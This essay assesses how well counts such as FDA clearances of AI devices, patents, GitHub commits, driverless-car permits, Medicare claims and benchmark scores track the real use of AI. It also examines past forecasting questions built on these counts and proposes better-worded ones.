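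The low share of streams doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI music, because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and says this is why so few people hear them. Still, if fraud remains at 85%, genuine listening to AI tracks is less than 0.5% of all streams. Deezer also plans to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months, so its catalog could shrink in a year when people make more AI music than ever.

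Software allows a better comparison because researchers can follow the work from writing code to delivering it to customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

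Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat overstates the difference. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work without supervision affect releases, because such agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is fairer to compare with 30%.

Use grew even less than releases. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had generally increased. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share didn't reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover the good ones, but the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, so it may miss some of the benefit.

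The rise in commits is good evidence of capability, because AI did help write that code. It is much weaker evidence of how much useful software people have gained. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes the same point about a larger increase. GitHub's search found 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. The search identifies AI commits by the tools' labels or the names of bot accounts, so part of this growth could come from more consistent labeling.

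Counts of patent applications inflate more easily than counts of grants, because an application counts before anyone approves it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that patent offices published ten times as many AI applications in 2019 as in 2013, and that examiners had not yet looked at most of them. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, ungranted filings rose from 42.2% of the total in 2015 to 67.4% in 2022. A count of filings therefore increasingly consists of inventions that no examiner has accepted. Many of these were probably still waiting for a decision, so the rise doesn't show that quality fell.

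The FDA's list should inflate more slowly than uploads or commits, because each entry needs a finished product, test results and the agency's agreement. But AI could make applications cheaper to prepare, and investors may reward a company for every clearance it announces. A fall in the share of new devices with any recorded use within two years of clearance would be a useful warning sign. Researchers could calculate this share for devices with their own billing codes.

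### Comparing the indicators

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence about each indicator. "Ease of gaming" means how easily someone could raise the number without improving what the forecaster cares about.

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | Ease of gaming | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearances | Permission to sell | Months after the decision, perhaps three years after a new technique | Moderate | Tracking firms and regulatory work |
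| First-of-kind authorizations | Device types that are new to the FDA | Often longer than for clearances | Low | Spotting new medical uses of AI |
| Patents | Claimed inventions | 18 months to publication, often two years or more to grant | High | Seeing where firms directed research |
| Driverless-car permits | Permission to test or operate | Short | Moderate | Spotting entrants and exits |
| Paid claims | Billed uses | Months to three years | Low to moderate | Tracking particular procedures |
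| Trips or miles | Use of a service | About two months | Low for paid trips, higher for miles | Measuring the level and growth of use |
| Outcome trials | Benefit | Often several years | Low | Testing whether patients gain |
| Direct capability tests | Capability | Days to months | Moderate to high | Ranking current systems |

Clearances get a moderate rating for gaming because a company can raise the count by updating a product often, but it needs evidence for each clearance. The FDA's review is only a small part of the delay. The consulting firm BCG and UCLA Biodesign found a median review time of 133 days for 691 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2024, compared with 106 days for similar devices without AI.

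First-of-kind authorizations, mostly De Novo grants, are harder to game and often slower because the applicant has no predicate device to rely on. They are also rare, with about six a year on the FDA's list since 2023, so a rise to nine in one year could easily be chance.

Patents are the easiest of these indicators to game because an applicant needs neither a product nor a customer. Driverless-car permit counts have a short delay because California keeps its list of permit holders current. They are rated moderately easy to game because a company has to log test miles to advance from one permit to the next, but can then keep the permit and barely drive.

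Paid claims are fairly hard to fake, because insurers check them and false billing is illegal. But a new billing code can make recorded use jump even when practice has hardly changed. Data companies publish recent claims within months, while academic studies published in 2026 often use data that ends in 2023. Claims also cover few products. IntuitionLabs cites trade reporting that the agency that runs Medicare had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices by mid-2024.

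Paid trips are hard to inflate because each one needs a paying passenger, whereas empty cars also add miles. California's quarterly reports become public after a delay of about two months.

Outcome trials are slow because researchers must recruit patients and wait for illnesses to develop. If they register the main endpoint in advance, they can't easily switch to a more flattering one, but a company can still avoid running a trial.

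Direct capability tests are the fastest indicator, since testers can run them as soon as they have access to a system. Developers can train on the test questions or publicize only their best scores, so scores from secret questions and independent testers deserve more trust. Scores are also better for ranking systems than for measuring how far apart they are. A system that improves from 40% to 60% isn't necessarily 50% more capable, because the remaining questions may be much harder.

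### Real forecasting questions about counts

Several forecasting platforms have asked people to predict these counts. To address whether the United States will keep its lead in AI, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER) split the question into smaller signals that a crowd could forecast, including patents. Burton (2022) explained in *New question release* that the platform viewed patents as "a measure of commercially successful innovation". That overstates what patents show, because an applicant doesn't have to sell anything to get one.

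One forecasting question went wrong because its source changed its numbers. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the world's AI patents will be granted in China* (2022) relied on Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), which gave China 5.9% of the AI patents granted in 2021. Forecasters sensibly gave a 73% probability that China's share for 2022 would be between 5% and 7%. Two editions later, Stanford HAI put that share at 61.1%.

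China can't have gained that much in a year. Worldwide grants rose by 62.7% between 2021 and 2022, so both shares could be right only if China's grants rose about 17-fold while grants elsewhere fell by a third. The method or the underlying data must have changed. A careful forecaster could have noticed a problem in the 2022 edition, which gave North America 57% of grants and the United States 39.6%. That would have left about 17% for Canada, nearly three times China's share.

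The platform was supposed to resolve the question using the 2023 edition, but years later still listed it as awaiting resolution. The same is true of a companion question on the American share, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the world's AI patents will be granted* (2022).

The platform also had trouble defining the event. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many AI related patents will be published in the U.S* (2022), a clarification described publication as following approval. Patent offices usually publish an application before deciding on it, so forecasters could have predicted grants when the question counted applications.

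A question can even resolve cleanly and give the wrong impression of what happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked *Will the FDA have authorized a medical device that incorporates LLM-based functionality*, with a deadline of 31 March 2026. The crowd put 99% on "No", and the platform resolved it that way. But the FDA had cleared UpDoc, the insulin app that very probably uses a large language model, three months earlier. The resolution criteria relied on official announcements and FDA documents, which don't mention UpDoc's AI.

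Questions about the FDA's total have had smaller problems. At one point, the median forecast from 17 people on Metaculus' *When will the US FDA authorize 1,000 AI/ML-enabled medical devices?* (2023) was June 2025. Based on the decision dates on the current list, the thousandth authorization came around August 2024, but the public list that month had only 954 devices, according to Manifold's *Greater than 1200 AI medical devices cleared by the FDA*. A question about decision dates could therefore resolve months earlier than one about the published total.

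On the same Manifold page, traders gave a 25% chance that the total would pass 1,200 by the end of 2024. That would have required about 250 more entries in under five months, but one trader had counted only 107 authorizations in nearly all of the first half of the year. In another market, traders gave a 16% chance that the FDA would clear 1,000 AI devices during 2024 alone. The list now has 235 for that year. Some traders probably thought the question was about the cumulative total.

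### Wording a question so that it tracks use

A few existing forecasting questions are about outcomes closer to use. Manifold's *How many ML/AI-powered clinical diagnostic tests will become standard-of-care* counts the tests that will be in diagnostic guidelines by 2033, and its expected answer is 17. Inclusion in a guideline is a much better sign of use than a clearance, but doctors don't always follow guidelines, and someone has to judge which tests count.

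The Metaculus question *When will AI independently prescribe the majority of medication in the U.S.?* is directly about use. Its median forecast is November 2046, so forecasters would wait decades to learn whether they were right. The threshold is also so high that AI's share could rise from 1% to 40% without resolving the question.

A question with a shorter horizon could use a billing code that applies only to AI, such as the one for diabetic eye screening:

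> How many AI screenings for diabetic eye disease will traditional Medicare pay for in 2027? The answer is the first full-year total Medicare publishes for the billing codes that apply only to these screenings, including any replacement codes. If Medicare publishes no total by the end of 2029, the question is void.

This question counts screenings, so one heavily used product matters more than ten unused ones. It is limited to one procedure so that new codes for unrelated AI can't raise the answer. Using the first published total avoids disputes over later revisions, and the final sentence covers the case where the source disappears.

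Medicare could change what it covers, which would alter the number of paid screenings even if clinics did just as many, so a companion question on submitted claims would help. Dividing the total by the number of Medicare patients with diabetes would show how much of the need AI meets. The original question also leaves out radiology software that hospitals never bill for.

Questions about driverless cars are easier to write, because California already publishes counts of paid trips. A forecasting platform could ask how many paid driverless trips companies will report for the last quarter of 2027, instead of how many companies will hold a testing permit at the end of that year. The question would resolve within a few months of the quarter's end.

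If a platform wants to ask about the FDA's list anyway, it should specify the decision dates to count and the day someone downloads the list. For example, it could ask how many entries with a 2027 decision date the list will contain on 1 July 2028. It should also say whether two clearances for one product count once or twice, and how the question resolves if the FDA stops updating the list. Asking this alongside the Medicare question every year would gradually show how often clearances and use rise together, which forecasters need to know to estimate a likelihood ratio.

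### What counts do well

Counts are a reasonable guide to regulatory workload, because each entry required a review. The average number of applications under review equals the number arriving per day times the average number of days each one takes. The FDA authorized 335 AI devices in 2025, with a median review of 142 days, so at any time it was reviewing roughly 130 devices that it would later authorize. The true workload was higher, because this estimate leaves out applications that failed, and a few very long reviews would raise the average above the median. BCG attributes the longer reviews of AI devices partly to a shortage of FDA staff who can regulate software, so a rising count is a good reason to expect more demand for such staff.

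The list also shows which firms are entering the field, as long as the analyst merges subsidiaries and counts each firm once. In 2025, 87 groups received their first authorization, which is evidence that new companies can still get products through the process, though the count doesn't show how many of them will survive.

A third use is to check whether companies believe a market exists. After the FDA created a product code for triage software in 2018, 27 manufacturers obtained clearances under it, and they are unlikely to have paid for the work unless they expected customers. By contrast, 18 of the 40 codes that began with a De Novo AI device have had no later clearance. Some of those codes are new, but an old code that no later applicant has used suggests that rivals see little money in it.

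Where the law clearly requires authorization, a count of zero can be more informative than a large one. If no company has clearance for a kind of image-analysis software, American hospitals can't legally buy it as a finished product, and anyone forecasting wide commercial use next year would need a very good reason. Before relying on a zero, a forecaster should search the FDA's full database of clearances, because an AI device can be missing from the AI list, as UpDoc shows.
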